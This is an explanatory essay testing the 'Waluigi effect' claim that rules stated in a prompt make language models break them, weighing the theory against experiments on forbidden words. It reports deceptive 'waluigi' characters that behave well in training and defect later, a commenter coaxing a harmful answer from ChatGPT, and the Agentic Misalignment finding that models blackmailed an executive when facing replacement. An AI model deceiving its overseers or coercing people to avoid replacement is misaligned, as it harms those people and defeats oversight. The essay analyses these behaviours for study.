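# "Rules exist in contexts where they are broken": whether stating rules in a prompt leads language models to break them

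## What the argument says

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People who deploy a chatbot usually steer it with a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. System prompts tend to contain rules, such as a ban on giving legal advice or on mentioning competitors. In March 2023 Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, that such rules can lead a model to break them, because people mostly write a rule down where somebody is breaking it. A program that imitates human text may therefore learn to write a violation after a stated rule.

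Nardo claims that models break a rule more often when the prompt states it than when it doesn't. Testing this requires comparing the violation rate, meaning the share of runs in which the model does what the rule forbids, with and without the rule in the prompt. The rate without the rule is the no-rule baseline. A broken rule on its own is no evidence for the claim, because models sometimes break rules anyway.

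### How a prompt works as evidence

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Further training turns it into an assistant model, which follows instructions and behaves helpfully.

Nardo starts with the base model. If someone types "What's the capital of France?", the likely continuation is "Paris", because correct answers often follow questions on the internet. But wrong answers do too, so when asked which colour angers a bull, a faithful model of internet text will often produce "red", a popular misconception. In *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells the case of a user who got a dumb answer from a model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart one. On Alexander's reading, the model had only been completing a text in which the question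 appeared, and the new wording gave it a different text to complete.

Alexander was discussing an essay of September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, the source of what people now call the simulator picture. A model, on this picture, has no fixed character. It imitates whatever might have produced the prompt, and where several candidates fit, it blends them. Nardo calls each imitated character or process a simulacrum and gives a rough formula for the blend. Let X be some process that writes text, say a type of forum or a type of novelist. Training gives X a starting weight, P(X). Once the prompt is in, the weight of X becomes proportional to

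P(X) × X(prompt),

where X(prompt) is the probability that X would have written those words. The model's next word is then a mixture of what every X would write next, each counted by its weight. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and Nardo claims only that models follow it approximately.

A prompt can therefore backfire. Describing a character as smart and honest should improve the answers, since characters with that description tend to answer well. Describing her as having an IQ of 9,000 should make them worse, because such people exist only in fiction, and fictional geniuses make mistakes whenever the plot depends on them. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the text and the model can treat it as more fiction. Nardo tested none of this, as one commenter complained. But the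 same reasoning applies to rules. On the simulator picture, a rule in a prompt changes the probabilities of what comes next, as any other sentence does, and has no special authority over it.

### The Waluigi effect and its explanations

According to Nardo's definition of the Waluigi effect, after developers train a model to satisfy a desirable property, it becomes easier to elicit the exact opposite. Although this definition mentions training, Nardo also applies it to prompts. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is the wicked counterpart of Luigi, and Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)* traces the term to Twitter posts of February 2023. Nardo calls the character that the developer asked for a luigi and its opposite, which may be posing as the luigi, a waluigi. He conjectured that models tend to collapse into waluigis as a conversation goes on.

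The argument about rules is the first of three explanations in the post. Nardo sums it up as ["Rules normally exist in contexts in which they are broken."] The second is that specifying a character takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite then takes only a little more, because one can reverse each trait already given. The third is that plots with a protagonist usually have an antagonist with inverted traits, as Cruella De Vil inverts the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians*, so a description of the hero makes the villain a natural continuation.

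These explanations seem to differ, though Nardo regards them as one explanation in different words. The point that opposites take little extra information to specify would hold even if nobody ever broke a rule, whereas the point about rules depends on where and when people write rules down.

### Bob, pink elephants and motorbike gangs

Nardo's example is a short dialogue. Somebody wants a chatbot that dislikes croissants, and writes a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees and jeers at France. Alice tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question becomes Alice's next line, and the model answers as Bob.

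Nardo asks the reader to imagine finding these lines on the first page of a novel. Nardo guesses that Bob lives under a breakfast dictatorship, is deceiving the breakfast police, and will start the uprising that brings them down by the end of the book. The lines could also come from a romantic comedy or an advert in which Bob simply dislikes croissants. The model therefore continues with a mixture of the two Bobs. Alice's questions do little to distinguish them, since a frightened croissant lover would give the same answers as a sincere hater. Nardo adds that this waluigi is more a rebel or a criminal than an evil twin.

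Alice describes Bob to his face but doesn't forbid anything, and the reader infers a rule because the description is so odd. Nardo added examples with actual rules in an edit, to extend the claim beyond fiction. Someone who finds the rule "DO NOT DISCUSS PINK ELEPHANTS" on an online forum will think it more likely than before that users there discuss pink elephants. Someone who learns that a country has a law against motorbike gangs will think it more likely that the country has such gangs. Nardo writes that GPT-4 will make the same inference.

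Both inferences are sound when they are about places, and they can be strong. Suppose that members keep bringing up pink elephants on 10 forums out of 1,000. Moderators on five of those ten post a rule against it, and a moderator on one of the other 990 posts the same rule for no reason. Five of the six forums with the rule have the habit, so a visitor who sees the rule should put the chance of the habit at about 83%, compared with 1% for forums in general.

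A visitor who sees an unfamiliar rule can infer that people have been breaking it. For the argument to work, a model must be able to do the same, because a deployer's rules may be as unfamiliar as a forum's ban on pink elephants. Nardo's key step is that the model keeps finding rules close to cases of people breaking them in its training text, and extends the pattern to rules it has not met. It would have to learn roughly that, for any X, text that forbids X contains more X than text that does not. This regularity is no more abstract than the one that lets a model answer a question nobody has asked before. For this step, though, the post relies on the reader finding the examples natural, and offers neither a count of how often rules and violations occur together in training text nor an experiment on whether the pattern transfers.

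### Chekhov's gun

A closely related argument starts from Chekhov's gun. Anton Chekhov advised young playwrights to cut whatever a story does not need, so a gun on stage should go off at some point. Readers can therefore predict that somebody will probably fire it. A rule in a story can create the same expectation. When Bluebeard forbids his wife to open one particular door, the audience knows that she will open it.

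One commenter on Nardo's post restated the argument along these lines, without naming Chekhov, and dismissed the terminology of superposed simulacra as unnecessary. The commenter wrote that whatever an author brings up may matter later, and that plots often contain rebellions and reversals. If a story stresses how much a character hates something, the character becomes more likely to have a change of mind, as in the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*.

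In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, Charniak and Goldman (2013) explain why this kind of prediction is reasonable in stories but not elsewhere. They wrote the paper around 1989, while building a program to understand simple English stories. In one of their examples, a man wants to kill himself, and the next sentence mentions his family's old pistol. Readers of a story would put the chance that he tries to use it above one in five. The same facts about a real friend would not justify an estimate nearly that high.

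The difference, on their account, lies in selection. Suppose an author is k times as likely to mention an object that plays a part in a character's plan as to mention an arbitrary object:

P(mention | part in the plan) / P(mention) = k.

Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(part in the plan | mention) / P(part in the plan) = k.

Mentioning an object in a story multiplies the probability that it matters by a factor k. Charniak and Goldman guess that k is very large, because authors leave out nearly everything in a scene but mention a good fraction of what the characters use. In real life, nobody selects the facts we observe for their relevance, so k should be close to 1.

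The pink-elephant inference uses the same algebra, with "a moderator posts the rule" in place of "mention" and "people here do the forbidden thing" in place of "part in the plan". But the reason for the selection differs, since a moderator writes a rule because of something that has already happened, whereas a novelist writes one because of something that will happen later in the story.

People also choose what goes into a prompt, and some researchers worry that models respond to that choice. In the experiments for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models in a simulated company learned of an executive's affair and often used it for blackmail when they faced replacement. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the researchers conceded that putting so many important facts together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model was inclined to use everything it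 had. But no model resorted to blackmail in control versions that kept the sensitive information and removed the threat and the conflict of goals. This result fits reasonably well with Charniak and Goldman's account, in which an object gains significance by fitting a plan already under consideration.

There is also some direct evidence that models have expectations about stories. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes internal features that respond to characters, action and relationships. Switching off the features for agency disrupted the sequence of events more than switching off the features for events. The paper calls its interpretation tentative, but if it is right, a rule in a story probably affects what comes next mainly through a character who might want to break the rule.

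### Four routes from a rule to a violation

Another commenter was unsure how much of the Waluigi effect came from story tropes and how much from opposites being easy to specify, and thought a clever experiment could separate the two. The possible causes need to be separated in the argument about rules too, because at least four mechanisms could make a model do what a rule forbids more often when the prompt states the rule than when it doesn't.

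In selection inference, the pink-elephant case, the presence of a rule suggests a setting where the forbidden behaviour is common. If this inference drives violations, the reason for the rule should matter a great deal. We can infer almost nothing about an aircraft's passengers from its smoking ban, because every aircraft has one. Likewise, a note explaining that the law requires all forums to post the pink-elephant rule should cancel the effect, even though the words "pink elephants" are still on the page, along with any expectation of drama they create. The inference also applies to everyone in the setting, including people the rule does not address.

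Under narrative expectation, the effect of a rule should depend on genre. A rule should raise the violation rate in a prompt that reads like a story, but do very little in a refrigerator manual. One commenter tried prompts in the form of a forum thread and reported fewer waluigis; Nardo answered that real forums also contain waluigis, only less cartoonish ones. The timing of violations is a sharper test of the two explanations. Under selection inference, one violation makes the next more likely, because it confirms that rules get broken in this context. Under narrative expectation, the first violation should remove at least part of the rule's effect, because the violation that the rule foreshadowed has already happened.

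The effect may involve no inference at all. In mention priming, a word or idea becomes more likely simply because it appears in the prompt, regardless of the context. In the discussion of Nardo's post, the closest anyone came to this idea was a former teacher's remark that reliably avoiding forbidden things requires keeping them vivid in mind. If priming is the cause, giving a model permission to discuss pink elephants, or mentioning them in passing, should increase its mentions of them as much as a ban does. A ban that doesn't name them, such as an instruction to keep to the forum's usual topics, should cause no increase. Priming should also affect forbidden words more than forbidden acts, since reading "elephant" leads much more directly to writing "elephant" than reading about deletion does to deleting a file.

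Under character inference, a rule is evidence about the character who has to obey it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, called Sydney in its prompt, had instructions in early 2023 that included not disagreeing with the user. A commenter on Nardo's post asked what people had expected from this, other than a simulation of a Sydney who needed such constraints and presumably hated them. janus had made a similar point on Twitter on 18 February 2023, in a post that Know Your Meme reproduces. It said that pushing a character to a one-sided extreme often calls up an opposing "shadow", especially when the restrictions are in the prompt, where the model can see them. The Bob example fits character inference as well as it fits narrative expectation.

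If models infer their character from the rules they are given, the effect of a rule should depend on whom it addresses and in what tone. A ban that applies only to a third party gives the model no evidence about its own character, and a polite request with a reason is weaker evidence of a rebellious character than a page of prohibitions in capitals. The most distinctive prediction is that the effect will spread to behavior the rule doesn't cover. A character who resents one rule is likely to be difficult in general, so a ban on mentioning pink elephants could make the model ruder or less honest on other subjects. An experiment that counted only mentions of pink elephants would miss this effect.

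## Whether the conclusion follows

The pink-elephant inference is from a rule to the kind of setting that has such a rule. Nardo draws a conclusion about how often people in that setting do what the rule forbids, which also depends on how far they obey rules.

### A rule that works and still predicts violations

Let R stand for the presence of the rule, V for a violation and h for a kind of setting, such as a rowdy forum or a quiet one. The chance of a violation given the rule is then a sum over all the kinds of setting:

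P(V | R) = Σ P(V | R, h) × P(h | R).

A rule raises P(h | R), the probability of setting h, for settings where violations are common, and this raises the total probability of a violation. But if anybody obeys the rule, it also lowers P(V | R, h), the probability of a violation within each setting, which reduces the total. The argument gives no reason to expect the first effect to be larger.

An invented example shows how both can operate at once. Suppose that one forum in five is prone to pink-elephant talk. Moderators post the rule on 60% of the prone forums and 5% of the others. The rule cuts the share of threads that mention pink elephants from 50% to 30% on prone forums, and from 2% to 1% elsewhere. For 1,000 forums, this gives:

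| Kind of forum | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prone | 120 forums, 30% of threads | 80 forums, 50% of threads |
| Other | 40 forums, 1% of threads | 760 forums, 2% of threads |
| All | 160 forums, 22.8% of threads | 840 forums, 6.6% of threads |

The rule reduces pink-elephant talk everywhere, yet forums with it have more than three times as much of that talk as forums without it. This is because forums prone to such talk make up three quarters of the forums with the rule and less than a tenth of those without it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

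A moderator who looked at the bottom row and deleted the rule would make things worse. But if a language model has to continue a page from an unknown forum, and the page shows the rule, 22.8% is the right prediction. A deployer who adds the rule to a prompt may therefore get more pink elephants, even though the same rule would reduce them on any real forum. Pointing out that correlation isn't causation doesn't answer Nardo's argument, because a text predictor learns from correlations.

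But the result depends on the numbers. Suppose moderators copy their rules from a template, so that half of the other forums also have the ban. Pink elephants then come up in 7.7% of threads on forums with the rule, against 10% on forums without it. With the original posting rates, the rule would also predict fewer violations if stronger obedience cut the talk on prone forums to below about 8% of threads.

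The selection effect also depends on how much the model already knows about the setting. If earlier text has established that the forum is prone, the rule can't make that any more likely, and only the deterrent effect remains, a drop from 50% to 30%. A system prompt usually reveals a lot about the setting, such as the company, the chatbot's job and the likely users. Some uncertainty will remain, since a deployer who bans a topic may have had trouble with it before, but the selection effect should be much weaker there than on a page from an unknown forum.

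Research on negative sentences offers a useful comparison. The psychologist Peter Wason once claimed that in real life negatives are false. According to Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, he meant that people normally use negatives to correct a misconception, as in "Mr. Heath is not dead". In an experiment Wason published in 1965, people were quicker to complete a sentence such as "Circle No. 7 is not red" when all the other circles were red.

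Someone who hears that sentence without seeing the circles can guess that the others are red, but also learns that circle 7 isn't. A denial thus makes what it denies more likely in the surroundings and less likely in the case in question. A rule should also make what it forbids less likely in the case it covers, though by less than a denial would, since people can break rules. Wason timed human readers, so his results don't show which effect is larger in a model's training text.

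### What assistant training changes

The forum example is about text that people write for each other. One commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* expected the problem to mostly disappear once developers trained models on enough conversations with helpful AI assistants. The training text of early 2023 contained few such conversations, so a model had to improvise them from other material. If it saw many in which the assistant stayed good and corrected its small lapses, it would learn that these conversations are a separate kind of text, where the dynamics of human stories generally don't apply. In terms of the formula, training adds a setting in which violations are rare, and the model recognizes that setting by the chat format.

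Someone replied that the same evidence also favours anything harmful that has looked helpful so far. On this view, training makes a model more helpful overall, but its remaining failures will be strange.

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Nardo argued that this cannot remove deceptive waluigis. A character who secretly loves croissants but pretends to hate them gives the approved answers, so he gets good ratings and survives along with the character who really hates them. One critic answered that waluigis are by definition more likely to go off script, and that whenever one does so during training, it gets a low rating and becomes less likely. Waluigis that rarely go off script are reduced less than the others, but training doesn't favour them over luigis.

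Another critic asked how this training would make matters worse, as Nardo had said it probably does. Showing that a deceptive character would get good ratings isn't enough. A character that behaves well for a while and then rants about toaster ovens would get good ratings too, and nobody worries about that one. If the deceptive character always behaves like a luigi in training, the ratings won't lead training to strengthen it relative to the luigi.

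Nardo replied with a thought experiment in which someone starts killing the badly behaved members of a population of 1,000 simulacra. The rest see this and become deceptive to survive. A commenter objected that training gradually adjusts a single set of beliefs, and that there is no crowd of characters watching one another.

One commenter suggested a more concrete mechanism, a circuit in the network that depends on some internal quantity. If that quantity is always positive during training, then training never tests what the circuit does when the quantity is negative, and an unusual prompt might later make it negative. The commenter had found neurons in GPT-2, a small early model, that normally take only slightly negative values but turn positive under a specially designed prompt. In a separate test, a program trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from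 its usual value. Somebody pointed out that a waluigi would have to be competent at the wrong thing, not just incompetent.

Nardo also cited experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models with more of this training were generally more likely to express worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. A critic noted that these experiments mostly used yes-or-no questions with one-word answers, so they could not show a character changing over a conversation. Most of the personality measures had also changed in the way a developer would want, with more agreeableness and less psychopathy.

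I think the critics have the stronger case against the claim that training strengthens waluigis. It is much easier to believe that some bad behaviour survives training, but that isn't enough to establish Nardo's conclusion about rules. A character that obeys whenever it might be rated will also obey in ordinary conversations that resemble the rated ones. It might misbehave in unusual situations, but we would still need a reason why stating a rule brings those situations about. One commenter suspected that the whole impression arose because OpenAI's training had made ChatGPT harder to provoke into meanness, so people took more notice when somebody managed it.

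### Plots and ordinary conversations

The commenter who tried forum-style prompts objected that real conversations don't follow plots. Nardo replied that a user can just as easily write in the style of a novel and give more weight to fiction, so a forum format doesn't protect against someone who wants the chatbot to misbehave. This is a fair point about attacks, but it doesn't address the case where a deployer states a rule and a user asks an ordinary question.

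The story features described in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* also bear on this objection. Switching them off in three base models made the models worse at predicting text, and the size of this effect correlated with how story-like the text was (0.83 to 0.86). Switching off random features gave correlations close to zero. This gives some support to the idea that narrative expectation depends on genre, although the experiment did not involve rules. The objection also does not affect the pink-elephant inference.

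Characters in stories also turn from bad to good. Commenters mentioned Captain Renault in *Casablanca* and the reformed supervillains of *Megamind* and *Despicable Me*. One described a prompt about an AI named VAUNT, which frequently took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent. Nardo guessed that characters who only pretend to be bad have little weight. He added that they are not very reassuring, since a double agent still deceives people and gives out forbidden information.

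Another commenter had used Nardo's method to get one harmful answer out of ChatGPT, but it went back to being a well-behaved assistant and refused when asked for more. Nardo asked how anyone could know that the refusal came from a luigi rather than a deceptive waluigi. The commenter was about 90% confident that it did, because a sincere assistant is the simpler explanation and fits nearly everything else ChatGPT does. Nardo's question also makes the theory harder to test, because if good behaviour can always come from a disguised waluigi, evidence against the theory has to come from comparing violation rates rather than from any single refusal.

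### The collapse conjecture

Nardo's conjecture that chatbots collapse into waluigis depends on an asymmetry. Good behaviour never rules out a waluigi, because a waluigi can imitate a luigi, but a single outburst in favour of croissants rules out the luigi. Nardo concluded that an outburst must come eventually because one is possible at every step.

Commenters found the mistake with a toy case. Luigi always outputs A, waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the model starts with a 50% probability on each character. Luigi is twice as likely as waluigi to output A, so each A doubles the odds in favour of luigi. After n outputs of A, the probability of waluigi has fallen to 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The probability that the first n outputs are all A is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 50% as n grows. The probability of ever seeing a B is therefore only 50%, the same as waluigi's starting probability.

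The conjecture partly holds if the model's memory is limited. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, and earlier text drops out. If it can see just ten outputs, its evidence for luigi never exceeds ten As, and the probability of waluigi never falls below 1/1025 until a B appears. The chance of a B at each step is then at least 1/2050, so a B is certain to appear eventually in an endless conversation. If waluigi outputs only B after that, the model will continue as waluigi.

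"Eventually" can be a very long time. Once ten As fill the memory, the average wait for a B is about 2,000 outputs, but if the memory has room for a hundred As, the wait is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ outputs. A more careful waluigi, who outputs B only once in a hundred times, is harder to rule out. After a hundred As, his probability is still about 27%. Nardo thought that training would already have eliminated the careless ones.

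In the comments, Nardo conceded that the original argument was "sloppy". With unlimited memory and perfect updating, the model's weights would stay the same on average, and any drift has to come from the limits on memory. In a follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo added that waluigis are not the only states in which a model can get stuck, nor the most likely. A model can also repeat a phrase such as "the dog and the dog and" forever.

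Even a correct version of the conjecture would also apply to prompts without rules. In the toy case with unlimited memory, a rule could change the chance of ever seeing a B only by changing waluigi's starting weight, and whether rules do that is the original question.

### A formal model of the effect

The most ambitious attempt to derive the Waluigi effect mathematically comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a language model as a combination of components, each with its own probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on for what comes next. Nardo's blend is a weighted average of such predictions. Lee and colleagues multiply them instead:

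P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

Here o is an outcome (such as the next word), the weights β add up to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each component's profile, v, measures how strongly it favours each outcome relative to its own average. A component is aligned with Luigi if the covariance of their profiles is positive or zero, and opposed if it is negative.

Now somebody increases Luigi's weight by δ, while the model's overall probabilities may change by no more than a small amount ε. Something has to offset the push from Luigi. The theorem gives a minimum for the offset:

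gains by opposed components + losses by aligned components ≥ δ‖v‖² − (ε + r)‖v‖.

In this inequality, ‖v‖ is the size of Luigi's profile, r is an approximation error, and each component's gain or loss is weighted in proportion to its covariance with Luigi. If ε is small enough, the right-hand side is positive, and the model must offset some of Luigi's gain.

A waluigi does not have to provide the offset, however. If another component has nearly the same profile as Luigi, moving weight from that component to Luigi leaves the output almost unchanged, and no opposed component gains weight. Lee and colleagues exclude this possibility in a special case where Waluigi is the only opposed component and no aligned component loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi must then gain weight whenever ε is small enough. But the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi gains and no aligned component loses,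 Waluigi must lose weight. The conditions of the special case therefore can't all hold at once. The general inequality isn't affected, and it does force opposed components to gain when Luigi takes its added weight from neutral components.

In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, when both are limited to the same small amount of change. They present all of this as a theoretical baseline. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name parts of the probability model, and these parts need not correspond to anything researchers could find inside a real network.

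The assumption of a small overall change also limits what we can conclude about rules from the first theorem. The theorem is about the weights of components, but the violation rate depends on the model's combined output, which is assumed to stay nearly fixed. Waluigi could gain a lot of weight while the violation rate hardly moved, because Luigi's gain would cancel the effect. If a rule in a prompt changes the output substantially, as a deployer would hope, the minimum growth guaranteed by the theorem falls to zero or below, so the theorem no longer requires any waluigi to grow.

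## Experiments with forbidden words

A ban on a single word is the easiest rule to test, because a program can search every answer for the word. Most researchers who have tested such bans also measured how often models used the word without the rule.

### One-word answers

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small assistant model, on 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer. Some are unfinished idioms, such as "Spill the ___", and others ask for facts or common knowledge. Rana accepted a prompt only if another model, without seeing the intended word, gave that word as the best answer. Qwen had to reply in one word, either with no further instruction or with an instruction not to use the expected word.

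Rana calls the no-rule baseline "semantic pressure" and writes it P₀. It is the probability that the answer's first word is the expected one when the prompt doesn't forbid it. Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and fitted a curve to the violations:

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, but the averages rise steadily:

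| Chance of the word without the ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that use the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

A ban that fails 44% of the time is weak, but it still reduces the use of a word that the model would otherwise have used almost every time. At P₀ = 0.9, the curve gives a violation rate of about 39%, so the ban more than halves the use of the word. For the top band as a whole, Rana's figures imply that the ban lowers the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence against Nardo's claim in the case of words that the model is already likely to use.

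### Words the model would rarely use

Deployers often forbid things that a chatbot would seldom bring up anyway, so the lowest band is closer to the case of the pink elephants. The fitted curve gives a violation rate of 5% even for a word with a baseline of zero, but a smooth curve may simply fit badly at its end. The probabilities that Rana measured are better evidence. Rana counts a prompt as a failure if the model's top-choice answer under the ban contains the word. In the lowest band, the ban reduced the word's probability by 0.02 on average in the 942 successes, but raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures. The average change over the whole band is therefore

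(62 × 0.41 − 942 × 0.02) / 1,004 ≈ 0.007.

The ban seems to have made the word slightly more likely, by less than one percentage point. This estimate is calculated from rounded figures in Rana's paper and has no confidence interval. Because of the rounding alone, the increase could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Even if the increase is real, mention priming isn't the only possible cause. A probability near zero has little room to fall, so any added sentence that changes the model's answers might raise it on average. The ban may also act as a hint. The forbidden word is the best answer to every prompt, and in the lowest band Qwen usually fails to produce it. Since people rarely forbid an answer that nobody would give, an instruction not to say "beans" could help a model that can't otherwise complete the idiom. This would resemble the inference Nardo describes, but it would be about the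 answer to the question rather than about whether the setting is one where rules are broken. Banning a wrong answer with an equally low baseline would help to distinguish priming from hinting. Priming should make the wrong answer more likely too, whereas a hint should have much less effect because the word doesn't fit.

Across all the bands, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the word to be likely under the ban. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability substantially, but not enough to prevent failure.

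Rana also looked for priming inside the network. Language models use attention to draw on earlier words when choosing the next one, and a primed model might attend more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". Qwen did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why bans fail. The first version of the paper classified failures by such patterns without checking how often they appeared in successes. Rana later corrected this and several technical errors, and reran every experiment.

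A further test gave priming more support. For 250 prompts, Rana replaced the network's activity in its late layers, the last stages of processing, with activity from the run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the word's probability by up to 38 points. It lowered the probability by up to 15 points when the model had broken the ban, which suggests the ban had been promoting the word. But Rana took equal numbers of prompts from each band, so cases with a low baseline are overrepresented among the failures here.

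### White bears

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear, but people kept thinking about it. When they were later free to think about it, they did so more than people who had not first tried to suppress the thought. That rebound came after the ban ended, whereas Nardo predicts an increase while the rule is still in force.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for something similar in nine open models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts sets a topic, forbids a related word and then adds distracting text. For example, one prompt sets the topic of farm animals, forbids "sheep" and adds text about cows and pigs. The distracting text is on-topic material, bland filler or repetition, and can run to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then measured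 the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

In the reported experiments, rebound appeared immediately after the ban. It was strongest with distracting text on the topic and weakest with repetition. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little rebound or the opposite effect.

"Rebound" here has a particular meaning. For a distraction of length ℓ, the main measure is

log₂ P(word | ban, ℓ) − average log₂ P(word | ban, longest distractions).

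Both terms include the ban, so the measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability long after it, assuming that a distant ban no longer has an effect. But as the distraction grows, the topic and the word itself also become more distant. Suppose that "sheep" has a probability of 4% without the ban, 2% straight after the ban and 0.1% after a thousand tokens about something else. The measure would show a rebound of more than four bits, where each bit is a doubling, even though the ban had halved the word's probability.

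Mann and colleagues also define a suppression score, which compares prompts of the same length with and without the ban. This is the right comparison for testing Nardo's claim, but the paper gives no values for the score. It uses the distance measure for its findings on the size and persistence of the rebound, the differences between distractions and the exception for GPT-OSS-20B. Its conclusion that models become more likely to output a word after a ban therefore lacks a no-rule baseline.

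The researchers also switched off attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely. These opposing effects don't show that the ban makes the word more likely overall.

A forbidden word can also be a probable next word without the model breaking the rule. A blogger's *Literature Review* of the study points out that a model may give the word a high probability because it is likely to write something like "Okay, I will not mention X".

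### Taboo and ordinary conversation

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using certain obvious words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 194 Italian Taboo cards, comparing three ways of forbidding words with a version that forbade nothing. The first method listed the forbidden words in the prompt. The second blocked them during generation, either by excluding matching tokens in advance or by going back whenever a forbidden word appeared. The third found the internal feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word and steered the model away from it, without naming the words in the instructions.

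The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained a forbidden word exactly as listed:

| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Words blocked | Network steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 55.2 | 16.0 | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | 45.9 | 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 | not tested |

Stating the rule cut violations by at least 70% in every case. It also worked far better than steering, even though it showed the model every forbidden word. If naming the words made the model more likely to use them, the instruction far more than offset that effect. However, people guessed the answer from 23% of the descriptions written under a prompted ban, compared with 38% when the researchers blocked the words directly.

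The prompt didn't tell the models to avoid saying the answer, although saying it would ruin the game. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gave the answer away in 12.9% of descriptions when there was no ban, but in only 3.1% when the prompt listed forbidden clues. Perhaps the list made it obvious that the game was Taboo. In any case, the ban improved behaviour it didn't cover, whereas a rule that evoked a rebellious character should have made that behaviour worse.

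Taboo cards forbid words that people would naturally use, so they provide little evidence about words that would rarely come up anyway. An older paper, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), tested chatbots on dialogues designed to lead to a certain topic, with or without a system prompt telling them to avoid it and talk about an alternative. The ban raised the rate of mentions from 33% to 36% in OpenHermes-7B, which is the nearest thing to a backfire in actual output. It left the rate at 34% in the larger OpenHermes-13B, and reduced it from 33% to 25% in Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 33% to 13% in GPT-4.

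The increase for OpenHermes-7B is small, with a margin of error of 1.3 points on the difference. Some of it may also come from apologies that mention the forbidden topic. When a user asked about the topic, the OpenHermes models sometimes answered and then explained that they weren't allowed to discuss it. The judge, another copy of GPT-4, had to count any direct or indirect mention, so a refusal that named the topic could count as a violation.

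The result changed after the researchers trained both OpenHermes models to prefer replies that avoided a forbidden topic. On topics that were not in the training data, the ban now cut mentions from 34% to 17% in the smaller model and to 15% in the larger one, while the rate without a ban stayed about the same as before training. Whether a ban works depends partly on how well a model has learned to follow bans, as one would expect if assistant training matters more than the patterns of ordinary internet text.

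### Naming a word without forbidding it

Mention priming does occur when there is no ban. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, gave 15 models sentences with the last word missing, such as one about a man seeing his doctor about his ___. The same word completed four different sentences, with unrelated sentences in between. By the word's fourth appearance, the seven base models gave it a probability roughly 8 to 60 times as high as at first, if the paper's logarithms are natural. In the eight assistant models, the increase was only about two- to sixfold, and it faded as the gap between appearances grew. The word had been the correct answer each time, which probably made the models more likely to use it again.

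In a separate task, the models classified a repeated word as living or nonliving. Repetition helped every base model but made two of the assistant models less confident in the correct answer. Priming therefore seems weaker and less dependable after assistant training. This matters for deployed chatbots, although Nardo's argument starts from base models.

An experimenter could test whether a ban has any effect beyond priming by comparing four prompts: one that leaves the word out, one that mentions it in passing, one that forbids it by name and one that forbids it by description. Any difference between the named ban and the passing mention would come from the ban itself.

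Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used a design close to this one in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe scenes such as an arctic environment and measured how often it named a particular concept, such as a white bear. The model named the concept in 10.0% of outputs when the prompt didn't mention it, 12.3% when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, and 48.3% when the prompt asked for the concept.

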